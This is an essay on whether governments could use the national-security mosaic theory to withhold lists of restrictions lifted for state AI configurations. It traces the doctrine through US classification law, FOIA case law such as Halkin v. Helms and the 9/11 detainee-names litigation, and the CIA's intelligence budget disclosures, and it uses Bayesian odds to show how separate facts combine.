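# The mosaic-theory objection to publishing what government AI is permitted to do

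## What would be published, and why some say it would reveal secrets

The mosaic theory is a doctrine of national security law. It holds that individually harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined, so a government may withhold each of them. The name comes from an image a US appeals court used in *Halkin v. Helms* in 1978. American agencies have relied on the idea for decades to withhold lists, numbers and names from the public.

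The doctrine might also be applied to artificial intelligence. Companies that sell AI models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as help with breaking into a computer network, and forbid other uses in their terms of service. Governments want some of those restrictions lifted. An army or intelligence agency may receive a version with its own training, standing instructions and contract terms. Such a version is a state AI configuration, and anything it is permitted to do that the company's public version refuses to do, or that the public terms forbid, is a relaxed behavior. In the United States, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) expressly allows agencies to deploy "commercially or internally customized AI technologies" where an ordinary commercial product does not suit the mission.

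Some people want governments or companies to publish a list of the kinds of restrictions relaxed for government AI, each named in a few words, without operational detail. Legislators and voters could then see which refusals the state has had removed and debate whether removing them was right. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already published some exceptions for government customers.

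How much a list gives away depends on how finely it cuts. The entries below are invented.

| Category | Detailed rule | Operational fact |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber assistance | The model may write attack code for one named make of industrial controller | In March a unit used the model to enter a particular ministry's mail server |
| Foreign intelligence analysis | The model may identify private individuals in intercepted messages in four named languages | The model is translating traffic from a particular undersea cable |
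| Military targeting support | The model may rank targets up to a stated estimate of civilian deaths | The model ranked the targets for last week's strike |

### The objection in four steps

Nobody needs the mosaic theory to oppose publishing the right-hand column, or a good part of the middle one. The theory matters because it reaches the left-hand column too. Set out as an argument, the objection runs:

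1. Adversaries collect fragments of information about a government's AI programs and combine them.
2. A published category list would give them fragments they lack.
3. Those fragments, added to the ones they already hold, would reveal a capability that the government has good reason to hide.
4. The harm from this would outweigh the public benefit of the list.

The government should therefore withhold the list, even if no line on it is sensitive by itself.

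Premise 1 needs little defense, since the United States does the same thing. The White House has told the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to collecting and analyzing intelligence on threatening foreign AI technologies, including their uses and the policies that govern them. Foreign services presumably have similar orders about American ones. Premises 2 and 3 are factual claims that can be true of one list and false of another. Premise 4 is a value judgment, and the law strongly affects who gets to make it.

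Premise 3 is about capability, but a list might reveal any of four things: capability (what the system can do), permission (what it may do), actual use (what an agency has done with it), and limits (what it still refuses or cannot do). A category list gives only permissions. A reader who finds "offensive cyber assistance" on it does not learn whether the model is good at the task or whether anyone has ever asked for it. An adversary has to infer those things, and the inference is weaker than it seems, because a cautious lawyer may have negotiated a permission that the agency never uses. Anyone can test the public version of the model, and that may be a better guide to its skill than a contract.

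Limits are harder to publish safely, because readers who know that a list of permitted uses is complete can infer that the system still refuses everything else, and an adversary can plan around those refusals. Courts have accepted similar concerns. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, the department's own account of the case law, includes a 1985 decision that protected the number of attackers a nuclear facility should be able to repel, because an attacker could use it to work out how large a force to bring. In a 2017 case about diplomatic records, the State Department persuaded a judge that an expert could predict which country belonged in a gap in an alphabetical list. A list marked as incomplete reveals much less about the system's limits, though it also gives the public less information.

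### How fragments add up

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how harmless facts could combine into something revealing. It is easiest to use with odds, where a 10% chance is 1 to 9. Each new fact multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that fact if the secret program exists, divided by the probability of seeing it if the program does not.

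*odds after the fact = odds before the fact × P(fact, if the program exists) ÷ P(fact, if it does not)*

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a foreign analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a secret American program exists, then learns a fact that is three times as likely to be true if the program exists as if it doesn't. The odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance. A second independent fact of the same strength makes them 9:9, or 50%, and a third makes them 27:9, or 75%. Any one of these facts alone would leave the analyst thinking the program probably doesn't exist, but all three together would lead the analyst to assume it does.

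The multiplication works only if the facts are independent, meaning that learning one does not change how strongly the next one points to the program. Suppose instead that the three facts are newspaper reports based on the same press release. Once the analyst has read the first report, she would expect the other two whether or not the program exists, so their likelihood ratios are 1 and the estimate stays at 25%.

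The lines of a category list may well share a source in this way. If an agency's lawyers asked for a standard bundle of ten permissions, the ten lines reflect one decision. An analyst who treated them as ten independent clues, each with a ratio of three, would multiply the odds by almost 60,000, which is far too much.

Dependence between facts can also strengthen the objection. Imagine that a company's list gives the permissions of "customer 7", and a separate procurement notice gives customer 7's street address. Each document reveals little alone, but together they identify the agency. The mosaic theory fits this situation best, and the disclosure comes from a specific link between two documents rather than from the number of facts in circulation.

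The size of the ratio depends on how detailed the published permission is. Suppose an agency would obtain the permission "offensive cyber assistance" with 90% probability if it ran the secret program and 60% if it did not, since plenty of agencies would want the permission just in case. The ratio is 1.5, and the analyst's estimate rises from 10% to about 14%. A rule that names one make of industrial controller might have a 30% probability with the program and 1% without it. The ratio is then 30, which raises the estimate from 10% to about 77%, a larger increase than the three facts above produced together.

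The effect of a disclosure also depends on the public baseline, which is what a competent adversary already knows or strongly suspects beforehand. An analyst who already sees a 90% chance that the program exists, and then learns a fact with a likelihood ratio of three, moves only to about 96%. To show that this added confidence would harm the country, someone still has to explain what the adversary would do differently, and US classification rules call for that explanation, at least on paper.

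### What US law lets agencies withhold

Those rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in August 2026. That month the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification across the government, published *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), in which its director described the order as the text that defines the rules.

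Only certain people may classify information in the first place: the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials the President designates, and officials with a written delegation. An AI company cannot classify anything. Under section 1.3(e), a contractor that produces something it believes needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

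The official must satisfy three further conditions. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must fall within one of eight subject areas, which include military operations, intelligence activities, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that bear on national security. The official must also determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The ownership condition may matter more for AI lists than it first appears. A contract schedule that a company drafted for an intelligence agency easily meets it, but a usage policy that the company wrote for all its customers probably does not, even if a few paragraphs concern governments.

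Under the compilation rule in Section 1.7(e), officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the ordinary standard for classification and that the separate items do not reveal. This is narrower than the mosaic theory as people often invoke it, because the collection must reveal a particular new connection, like the one between customer 7 and its address, and a large number of facts is not enough.

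The Department of Justice treats compilation and mosaic as related but separate ideas. Compilation means combining items the government holds, as when a court in 1982 upheld the classification of collected information on Army combat units. In a mosaic, a government item is combined with information that is already public. Courts have accepted both ideas, and one ruled in 1998 that the combined result need not be self-evident. Either could apply to a category list. Its entries might together reveal something new, or a single entry might do so when combined with what journalists have already reported.

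Other parts of the order limit classification. Officials may not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need to, or in order to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. Under section 1.6(g), when only a small portion of a document is classified, they must put that portion in a classified addendum whenever practicable. A public list of categories with the detailed rules in a secret annex would therefore have the format of an ordinary government document.

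Most disputes over such records reach court through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. Exemption 1 of the act covers national security information only if officials have properly classified it, not merely if they could have. This requirement gives requesters limited protection, because section 1.7(d) of the executive order on classification lets senior officials classify a record after someone requests it, provided they do so document by document and have not already released it.

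Once an agency claims Exemption 1, it usually submits a sworn declaration describing the harm it expects. Judges ask whether the account is logical and plausible. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many of these cases, held in 2007 that "little proof or explanation is required beyond a plausible assertion" of proper classification. Courts accept that predictions of harm are always partly speculative. In national security cases, judges read the disputed documents in private only as a last resort. They also give little or no weight to outside opinion. The Department of Justice lists a former admiral, a former CIA agent and a former ambassador among the people whose views judges have set aside. An AI researcher who testified that a category list was harmless could expect much the same treatment.

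Two recent cases show roughly where judicial deference ends. In September 2025 a judge rejected withholdings by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence because, according to the Department of Justice's summary (2025), the office had used identical boilerplate for each one and had not tied any particular document to a specific harm. In April 2026 another judge upheld an Exemption 1 claim over proposals to restrict exports to foreign companies. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), the government won after supplemental briefing, by naming harms such as the exposure of intelligence-collection capabilities and targets. An agency that can describe a specific harm from releasing a list will probably win. It is harder for a court to check whether the description is true, which is one reason critics of secrecy distrust the system. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's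 *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026, Lauren Harper calls overclassification "rampant" and blames administrations of both parties.

Under Exemption 1, a judge may not decide that the public's interest in a list is worth the risk. The judge decides only whether officials classified the information properly. If they did, the Department of Justice notes, the court may not order any of it released. In these cases, the government therefore never has to prove premise 4 of the objection, the claim that harm outweighs benefit.

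Under section 3.1(d) of the order, officials should declassify information in "exceptional cases" where the public interest outweighs the need for protection. The agency head or a senior official has discretion to decide when that is so, and the section creates no right that a court could enforce. A requester may also ask for a declassification review, which can be appealed as far as an interagency panel whose decisions only the President can overturn. That route is slow. ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline.

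### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed NSPM-11, the current presidential policy on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It rescinded and replaced the earlier AI memorandum, NSM-25, and its associated guidance. It also required a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September, "to address sensitive national security issues". It is unclear whether officials met that deadline, and outsiders cannot know whether the annex deals with relaxed behaviors.

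The public text of the memorandum neither requires nor forbids agencies to publish a category list. It calls for a governance policy for AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, but leaves open whether the reports will be public. It also instructs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system that American personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Some of the actual permissions are therefore likely to be in contract terms.

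The public part does contain a short list of limits. National security agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. The administration evidently saw no danger in telling adversaries that much, but these limits are broad and partly repeat existing law, so they would hardly help an adversary plan. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, describes the memorandum's commitment to constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

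A separate proposal could make the mosaic argument unnecessary for some military records. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) reports that it would let the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", a label for sensitive but unclassified material. If Congress agreed, the Pentagon might be able to refuse a request for a category list without classifying anything.

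### Has anyone made this objection about AI?

No official or company seems to have argued explicitly in public that a list of permitted AI behaviors would reveal secrets when combined with other information. The objection is an easy extrapolation from the mosaic doctrine, and an agency lawyer asked for such a list would very likely think of it.

The closest real example concerns a journalist's request for records about Google's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In December 2018 Lisa Hershman, then the Pentagon's acting chief management officer, ruled in *Determination of the Chief Management Officer* (2018) that information about Maven, "individually or in the aggregate", would let an adversary identify capabilities and vulnerabilities in the department's approach to AI. She applied this to almost everything, including training data, source code,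 performance figures, and even the program's presence and intent. She weighed the public interest in three sentences and found that it did not outweigh the risk. The Intercept (2019) characterized her argument as a claim that releasing essentially any fact about Maven could cause death and destruction.

A federal court considered the claim in *Biddle v. Department of Defense*, after the Pentagon had withheld all of about 5,000 pages. In September 2024, Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the department's affidavit too vague to justify withholding them all. He could not see how an "approach" to AI counted as critical infrastructure, or how disclosure would expose any weakness in it. He denied both sides' motions and let them file again.

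*Biddle* is weaker evidence against the mosaic objection than it may look. The Pentagon relied on Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects, rather than Exemption 1. The statute here protects only information that would reveal vulnerabilities in defense infrastructure, and Kelly remarked that revealing "capabilities" did not seem to help the department under that wording. The classification order does list capabilities, so Hershman's sentence might have fared better under Exemption 1, with more detail to support it. Maven also differs from a category list in scale, since Hershman was defending the secrecy of a whole program, down to its source code, and a list of permissions would disclose almost none of that.

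A more recent case, outside national security, involved documents that describe AI models. The Internal Revenue Service tried to withhold much of the content of its AI "data cards" under Exemption 7(E), which protects law-enforcement techniques. According to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*, in October 2026 the judge granted the agency's motion in part and denied it in part.

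## The September 11 detainee lists, and the precedents behind them

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government detained more than a thousand people and refused to publish a list of their names. The Justice Department argued that a complete list would show terrorists how the investigation was going. A line of Cold War precedents supported this argument.

### The NSA and the antiwar activists

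The precedent that supplied the mosaic image was a lawsuit brought by twenty-seven people and organizations that had opposed the Vietnam War. They sued three telegraph companies and officials of five agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. They alleged that the NSA had acquired their international messages without warrants.

Much of the background was already public. Judge Robb described two NSA programs in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Under MINARET, which ran from 1967 to 1973, the agency monitored foreign electronic signals. Under SHAMROCK, the telegraph companies gave the NSA copies of telegrams entering or leaving the country. In both programs, NSA computers searched the messages for names on "watchlists" that other agencies had supplied. About 1,200 Americans were on the lists at some point, and the NSA sent out about 2,000 reports.

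The plaintiffs still did not know whether the NSA had intercepted any of their messages. The Secretary of Defense would neither confirm nor deny it. He invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when revealing it would harm national security. The trial court accepted the claim for MINARET but rejected it for SHAMROCK, because congressional committees had revealed so much about that program that confirming or denying interception seemed to pose no threat. The appeals court upheld the privilege for both.

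The plaintiffs had argued that disclosing the bare fact of interception would reveal nothing about the NSA's methods. Robb called this naive. A foreign government that had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs would know which communication circuits they had used. If it learned whose messages the NSA had acquired and whose it had not, it could compare the two groups and work out which circuits the agency was monitoring. One answer about one plaintiff might reveal little, but 27 answers could reveal a good deal when compared with the foreign government's own records.

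Robb then wrote, more generally, that intelligence gathering is "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work. Government lawyers were still using the phrase in 2002.

Robb also made the privilege easy for the government to claim. Courts owed "utmost deference" to claims of military or diplomatic secrets, a phrase he took from the Supreme Court's decision on President Nixon's tapes. A judge only had to find a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose such secrets. Because the plaintiffs' whole case depended on the ruling, the judges read the government's secret affidavits, and Robb reported that these reinforced their conclusion. Once the privilege applied, the plaintiffs could not overcome it, however much they needed the evidence. The plaintiffs offered to proceed on the watchlists alone, asking the court to presume that the NSA had intercepted anyone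 listed. Robb refused, partly because the computers also selected messages that merely mentioned a listed name.

Three judges of the full appeals court voted to rehear the case. One of them, David Bazelon, complained that the panel had upheld the privilege without weighing the plaintiffs' Fourth Amendment rights. He also thought it had ignored what was already public. The government had admitted in another lawsuit, *Jabara v. Kelley*, that the NSA had acquired six of one man's messages, and the trial judge in *Halkin* had heard the NSA's secret testimony and still saw no reasonable danger in answering questions about SHAMROCK. Bazelon, who had also read the secret affidavits, accused the panel of a "willing suspension of disbelief".

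### From wiretaps to freedom of information

Robb borrowed part of his reasoning from *United States v. Marchetti*, a 1972 decision about a former CIA officer who wanted to write about the agency. The appeals court upheld an order requiring him to submit his manuscripts to the CIA, which could remove classified material. In the passage Robb quoted, the court said a fact that seems trivial to the uninformed may matter greatly to someone with a broad view of the scene. It added that courts are "ill-equipped" to review secrecy classifications in foreign intelligence.

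The claim that adversaries can combine fragments is separate from the claim that judges cannot tell which fragments matter. The first could be true in a given case even if the second were exaggerated, but later courts tended to adopt the two together.

*Halperin v. CIA* (1980) brought the idea into FOIA cases. Morton Halperin, a former national security official, requested records of the CIA's dealings with private lawyers, and the agency withheld the lawyers' names and fees. The appeals court in Washington ruled for the CIA, comparing each item of intelligence to a jigsaw piece that may help place others even if it is unimportant by itself. The court relied on Exemption 3, combined with a statute instructing the head of the CIA to protect "intelligence sources and methods".

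The Supreme Court endorsed the jigsaw passage five years later in *CIA v. Sims*. The requesters wanted the names and institutions of researchers whom the CIA had paid to study how to modify human behavior. The justices held that the agency's director, who, unlike judges, knows "the whole picture", deserves "great deference". The CIA could withhold the names of both researchers and universities, because someone who knew the university might identify the researcher. The agency had already named many of the institutions, but the Court held that this did not oblige it to name the rest.

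In *Halkin* and *Sims*, a reader can follow the inference from the harmless fact to the secret, whether from a list of intercepted people to a circuit or from a university to a scientist. The detainee cases were harder because the government was protecting the general direction of an investigation, and it was less clear what anyone could infer from most of the names.

### The names of the detained

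The Center for National Security Studies and other groups requested the detainees' names on 29 October 2001. They also asked for the names of the detainees' lawyers, the dates and places of arrest, detention and release, and the reasons for holding each person. The groups wanted to check press reports that some detainees were being jailed without probable cause or kept from seeing lawyers.

In *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Sentelle (2003) sorted the detainees into three categories. The immigration service had held more than 700 people for violating immigration law, of whom 74 were still in custody by June 2002. Another 134 faced federal criminal charges, and the government had released their names. An undisclosed number were material witnesses, people a judge allows the government to hold so that they will testify.

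The main issue was Exemption 7(A), which protects law-enforcement records if releasing them "could reasonably be expected to interfere" with enforcement proceedings. The government did not claim Exemption 1, which covers classified information. The trial judge, Gladys Kessler, held that mosaic arguments belong only under Exemption 1 and that 7(A) requires an individual assessment of each disclosure. She gave the government fifteen days to release the names of the detainees and their lawyers, although any detainee could opt out. But she accepted a version of the mosaic reasoning for the dates and places of arrest, letting the government keep them secret because officials judged that they would help anyone trying to find patterns in the investigation.

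The appeals court reversed her on the names by two votes to one. Sentelle wrote that deference depends on the danger to national security, whichever exemption the government invokes. This considerably extended the mosaic theory's reach, because an official can claim Exemption 7(A) without classifying anything first.

Sentelle reasoned that al Qaeda would know roughly where its members had been around September 11. By comparing that knowledge with a complete list of detainees, it could see where the government was looking and which members the investigation had missed. He gave the example of a member whom the government had briefly detained, released, and kept under surveillance. If the group had never noticed the detention, publishing the name would end that person's usefulness as a source. He also expected terrorists to intimidate detainees who might cooperate.

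He relied heavily on the completeness of the list, observing that the groups were asking for the name of every person detained, not for "bits and pieces". The mosaic theory is usually about stray fragments. His argument is closer to the concern that a complete list of AI permissions would let readers infer what is missing from it.

Judge David Tatel dissented. He had no doubt that the government could properly withhold some of the information, but he objected to the court treating all of it alike. James Reynolds, the Justice Department official whose sworn declaration supported the secrecy, had conceded that some detainees might turn out to have no useful information. Tatel listed six men who, according to the *Washington Post*, had no connection to terrorist organizations, and asked what al Qaeda could learn from their names. Sentelle answered that such people might have known the hijackers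 or attended the same mosques. Tatel replied that this might be true of some of them, but that Reynolds had never sworn to it and that the court's only support was a newspaper article about one detainee.

Tatel argued that the different kinds of fact deserved separate treatment too. Reynolds had said that names combined with dates and places of arrest would reveal the investigation's direction. He had not said whether dates alone would do so, and he had given no reason for withholding release dates. But arrest and release dates together would show how long the government had held people, which was much of what the groups wanted to know. Tatel also doubted that the mosaic would be accurate. The detainees were only some of the people questioned, so if agents had detained two people in Detroit and questioned a thousand in Chicago, the list would point terrorists to the wrong city.

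The government had also published some names itself. At a June 2002 press conference about José Padilla's arrest, the Attorney General described when and where it had happened. The government explained in its brief that it chose its disclosures strategically. Sentelle accepted this, citing *Sims*. Tatel answered that in *Sims* the CIA's director had explained the strategy in an affidavit, whereas here the explanation came from lawyers, who have no intelligence expertise to defer to.

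Tatel's case for sorting the names seems stronger. He wanted only to send the case back so that the government could explain why it needed secrecy for each detainee or reasonably defined group, if necessary in an affidavit that only the judge would see. He suggested that the government might well succeed in withholding the places of arrest. Sentelle was probably right about members of al Qaeda, and Tatel was probably right about people al Qaeda had never heard of, but the majority's ruling didn't require anyone to separate the two groups.

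Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to check the government's claims about how it treated the detainees. In his opinion, Sentelle repeated the government's statement that every detainee had access to lawyers, the courts and the press. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court withholds detainee names in 'deference' to agency expertise*, the Justice Department's own inspector general had raised serious questions about those claims after the case was argued. With the names, outsiders could have contacted the detainees and asked whether they had that access.

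### Two courts on closed deportation hearings

Another difficulty with sorting came up in two lawsuits over the same detentions. On 21 September 2001 Michael Creppy, the chief immigration judge, ordered his colleagues to close every "special interest" deportation hearing to the press, the public and even family members. These were the hearings of people who might have connections to terrorism or know something about it. Court staff were not allowed to confirm that a case was on the docket. Newspapers in Michigan and New Jersey sued, and by October 2002 two federal appeals courts had ruled in opposite ways.

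The government's main evidence was a declaration from Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, who argued that harmless facts could become damaging when combined. One detainee's route into the country might reveal nothing important, he wrote, but the routes of all the detainees together would show a terrorist organization which ways of getting in worked and which did not. He also worried that omissions could reveal what the government did not know. If officials presented their evidence against a man without mentioning the attack he was planning, his associates could infer that the government was unaware of it.

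Watson opposed closing only the sensitive hearings, because the choice of which to close would show terrorists what the government considered important. This is the best argument against the sorting that Tatel later called for, since an organization that knew a member was in custody could draw conclusions if his name was missing from a partial list. But closing every special interest hearing also revealed information, though less. In the Michigan case, security officers turned people away at the courtroom door, and anyone who knew of Creppy's order could guess that the government had designated it a special interest case.

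The newspapers relied on the First Amendment. Since 1980 the Supreme Court has recognized a public right to attend criminal trials, and lower courts have extended it to other proceedings using the "experience and logic" test. Under that test, courts consider whether the kind of proceeding has traditionally been open and whether openness plays a significant positive role in it. If the right exists, the government can still close a proceeding, but it must show a judge that it has a compelling interest and that the closure is narrowly tailored, meaning no broader than that interest requires.

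The Michigan case concerned Rabih Haddad, who had overstayed a tourist visa and ran an Islamic charity that the government suspected of funding terrorists. In *Detroit Free Press, et al. v. Ashcroft, et al*, Judge Keith (2002) wrote for a unanimous court in Cincinnati that deportation hearings had generally been open. Congress had repeatedly closed the hearings of people stopped at the border but had never required deportation hearings to be closed. He reasoned that openness also helped prevent mistakes and abuse, especially since the government does not pay for deportees' lawyers.

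Keith then accepted the mosaic argument. He cited *Marchetti*, *Halperin* and *Sims*, deferred to the agents' judgment that some information from the hearings could impede the investigation, and disagreed with the trial court, which had found no compelling interest. The government still lost, because Creppy's order covered every special interest case and the immigration judge had made no specific findings before closing Haddad's. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2002), the court saw "no persuasive argument" against dealing with the government's concerns case by case. In a press statement, the Justice Department's director of public affairs, Comstock (2002), pointed out that the court had recognized the government's compelling interest, and disputed only the conclusion that the rules were too broad.

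Six weeks later the appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the same order by two votes to one. In *North Jersey Media Group, Inc.; New Jersey Law Journal v. John Ashcroft*, Chief Judge Becker (2002) thought the tradition of openness too weak to create a right. The regulation presuming that deportation hearings were open dated only from 1964, the law required some hearings to be closed, and officials often held them in places the public could not easily enter.

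Becker also changed the second question. Earlier courts had asked only what good openness did, and he pointed out that this approach could give the public a claim to attend the CIA's internal deliberations. He therefore also counted the harms, which he took from Watson's declaration. He admitted that Watson's predictions were "to some degree speculative" and that there was no concrete evidence that closed hearings had prevented attacks or would do so. But the concerns seemed credible, and the court would "not lightly second-guess them". Because he found no right of access, he did not have to decide whether Creppy's order was broader than necessary.

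Whether such a right existed affected the outcome more than the mosaic theory did. Both courts believed the FBI, but only the Cincinnati court required the government to justify the breadth of its rule. Judge Anthony Scirica, who dissented in Philadelphia, thought that closing special interest hearings might well be justified, but that the real issue was who should decide. Most deportation cases concern matters such as marriage fraud, not national security, so he would have recognized a general right to attend and let immigration judges make exceptions, with substantial deference to the government.

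The closed hearings may not have concealed much. In The Nation's *Letter From Newark*, a reporter involved in the New Jersey case described a detainee's lawyer walking out of a secret hearing and telling him all about it, as the rules allowed. Other detainees, whom the government considered possible terrorists, listened from the courtroom benches while they waited for their own hearings, and a serious adversary could have learned a good deal from them.

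The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that the Supreme Court declined to resolve the conflict. Sentelle sided with Becker in the detainee-names case the following year and held that the First Amendment right did not cover records from an executive investigation. Keith's scrutiny of breadth therefore does little to directly help someone suing for a document from an agency's files, such as a category list.

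### Can anyone test a mosaic claim?

In a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article, David Pozen accepted that the theory is basically valid, since fragments do sometimes reveal more when combined, but argued that agencies were applying it in ways nobody could falsify. Jameel Jaffer, then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, made the related argument in 2010 that the theory has no stopping point.

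Sentelle's opinion shows what Pozen meant. The plaintiffs argued that terrorist groups already knew which of their members were in custody. Sentelle replied that the court could not assess this, and that official confirmation would be valuable to the groups even if they did know. If they did not know about some detainees, he reasoned, the list would give them new information. On this reasoning, secrecy was justified whether or not the groups knew the facts. Earlier disclosures did not count against the government either. In *Halkin*, the plaintiffs pointed out that the NSA's admission in *Jabara* had caused no repercussions for national security. This was about the closest thing to a test of the predicted harm that anyone could offer. Robb answered that the government could decide to accept disclosure in one case and not in another. That may be right as law, but it leaves open whether the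 predicted harm had ever occurred.

The dispute over naming the detainees' lawyers illustrates Jaffer's point. The government refused to name the lawyers because, it said, reporters could call them and compile a list of their clients, and Sentelle agreed. Tatel objected that professional rules generally forbid lawyers to identify clients without consent, so it was doubtful that reporters could get the names this way. Once a court has accepted that a list is dangerous, anything that might help someone reconstruct it becomes dangerous too, and it is hard to say where the withholding should stop. The government might next withhold the names of the jails or their visiting hours.

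Defenders of the theory reply that judges cannot see the other pieces. Anyone who declares a fact harmless is guessing what a foreign intelligence service has on file, and the CIA can presumably guess better than a court. This is a serious point, and it justifies giving weight to an agency's account of the harm, but it does not excuse the agency from giving one. Officials can tell a judge, in a secret affidavit if necessary, which other facts the adversary probably holds, what it would infer from the combination, and what it would then do. Robb's explanation about the circuits covered the first two in a public opinion, in a case about some of the NSA's most sensitive work.

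Court records can partly show how often judges insist on such an account. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) studied lawsuits in which agencies had claimed Exemption 1. Earlier research had examined which features of a case, such as the composition of the panel, predicted the outcome. Perlin instead graded the quality of the agencies' sworn declarations and of their indexes listing each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. She then tested whether agencies with better submissions won more often.

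The quality of an agency's submissions had no statistically significant effect on whether the courts upheld its claim. When the submissions were substandard, the courts still upheld the claim 76.2% of the time. Those decisions were not necessarily wrong, since a badly written declaration can accompany a properly classified document. The study also covered Exemption 1 claims in general, of which mosaic claims are only a part, and it did not cover cases like the detainees', which the court decided under a different exemption. Still, Perlin provides evidence that agencies can often win without explaining themselves well, which was Tatel's complaint.

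Her article opens with a case in which a court looked more closely. In 1981 the *Washington Post* requested records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran the year before, and the dispute grew to cover 2,000 documents and 14,000 pages. The court appointed a special master, an outside expert who reviews evidence for a judge. Seven years into the lawsuit, the special master examined a sample of the withheld records and questioned some of the decisions. The Pentagon then reviewed the documents again and released many of them. One was the text of an Associated Press news story, a fact that could not be learned from the Pentagon's declaration or index.

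Perlin proposes a "probability reporting requirement", which she expects would make agencies consider more carefully what needs to stay classified. Such estimates would suit mosaic claims, because the theory concerns how much a new fact raises an adversary's confidence. The numbers would be rough and a judge could do little to check them, but an official who had to write down an estimate as low as 2% might decide to release the document.

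The FBI's own use of the theory has also led to a lawsuit. A requester named Shapiro asked for records of what the bureau thought about the mosaic theory and how it might be using it to handle FOIA requests. The trial court ruled for the FBI, but in 2019 the appeals court in Washington, which had also decided *Halkin* and the detainee-names case, reversed that ruling and sent the case back. According to Justia's *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), the bureau had not explained why it first listed certain files as responsive and then decided they were unrelated to the request, or how it knew that other files had been destroyed. These questions concerned how an agency had handled its files, which judges can check without predicting what a foreign intelligence service might infer.

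## The US intelligence budget total

Outsiders rarely find out whether a mosaic prediction was right, because when the government wins, the information usually stays secret. The total US intelligence budget is an exception. In 1999 the CIA persuaded a judge that publishing the total for one more year could damage national security. Congress later required the government to publish a total every year, and it has done so for almost two decades.

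### Aftergood's requests

The government had kept the total secret since the 1940s. In 1996 a commission chartered by Congress recommended publishing the amount the President requests for intelligence and the amount Congress appropriates. According to his CIA director, President Clinton was persuaded that disclosing the appropriation "will inform the public and will not, in itself, harm intelligence activities". He authorized Congress to release that figure, but Congress did not release it.

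Steven Aftergood, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, asked the CIA for the intelligence budget total under FOIA and sued when the agency refused. On 15 October 1997, the day its sworn justification for the refusal was due in court, the CIA released the total. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that a one-sentence legal filing gave the figure as $26.6 billion for fiscal 1997, which had just ended. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, said there would be no breakdown. In March 1998, after Aftergood told the CIA he intended to sue again, Tenet released the 1998 total, $26.7 billion.

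Aftergood also asked for the administration's budget request for fiscal 1999, and later for the amount Congress appropriated for that year. This time the CIA refused and defended its refusal in court.

### Tenet's argument

Tenet, in *Declaration of George J. Tenet*, gave the agency's reasons in April 1999. He wrote that he had to consider whether the figures would add to "the mosaic of other public and clandestine information" that adversaries held. His argument ran roughly as follows:

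1. A foreign intelligence service already knows at least what Congress and the press have said about American intelligence spending, and its spies may have told it more.
2. With totals for consecutive years, it can calculate the change. An increase suggests that American officials think their programs are inadequate, and a decrease suggests that they think the programs are more than adequate.
3. It can compare the change with news reports about programs that Congress has added or cut. If it has both the request and the appropriation, it knows exactly how much Congress added or removed, and can try to match that sum to those programs.
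4. It can also test guesses about where intelligence money is hidden in the published federal budget, since the guesses have to add up to the total. Each new total provides another check.
5. Once it knows what the United States is spending money on, it can move its own resources to frustrate those programs.

Tenet added that publication would save foreign analysts the work of estimating the total, freeing them for other efforts against the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Rebuttal to DCI Tenet* objected that this was an argument for absolute secrecy, since any published fact saves a spy some work.

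Tenet had to explain why the same reasoning had not kept him from releasing the 1998 total. He said he had first checked what the figure would reveal about trends, and the increase over 1997 had been less than 0.4%. Press reports put the 1999 total at around $29 billion, an increase of about 9%.

The third step is the closest to a true mosaic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the President requests $28 billion, Congress appropriates $29 billion, and newspapers report that Congress added money for a satellite program. A foreign analyst might conclude that the program got an extra $1 billion. But if Congress also made unreported cuts of $500 million to other programs, the satellite program actually got an extra $1.5 billion.

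The total covered hundreds of programs, so it gave an analyst one equation with hundreds of unknowns. A second year's total added another equation but also hundreds of new unknowns, because the program budgets changed too. The totals would help only an analyst who had already learned most of the program budgets some other way. As the Federation of American Scientists pointed out, 99 programs out of 100 could shrink while the hundredth grew enough to leave the total unchanged.

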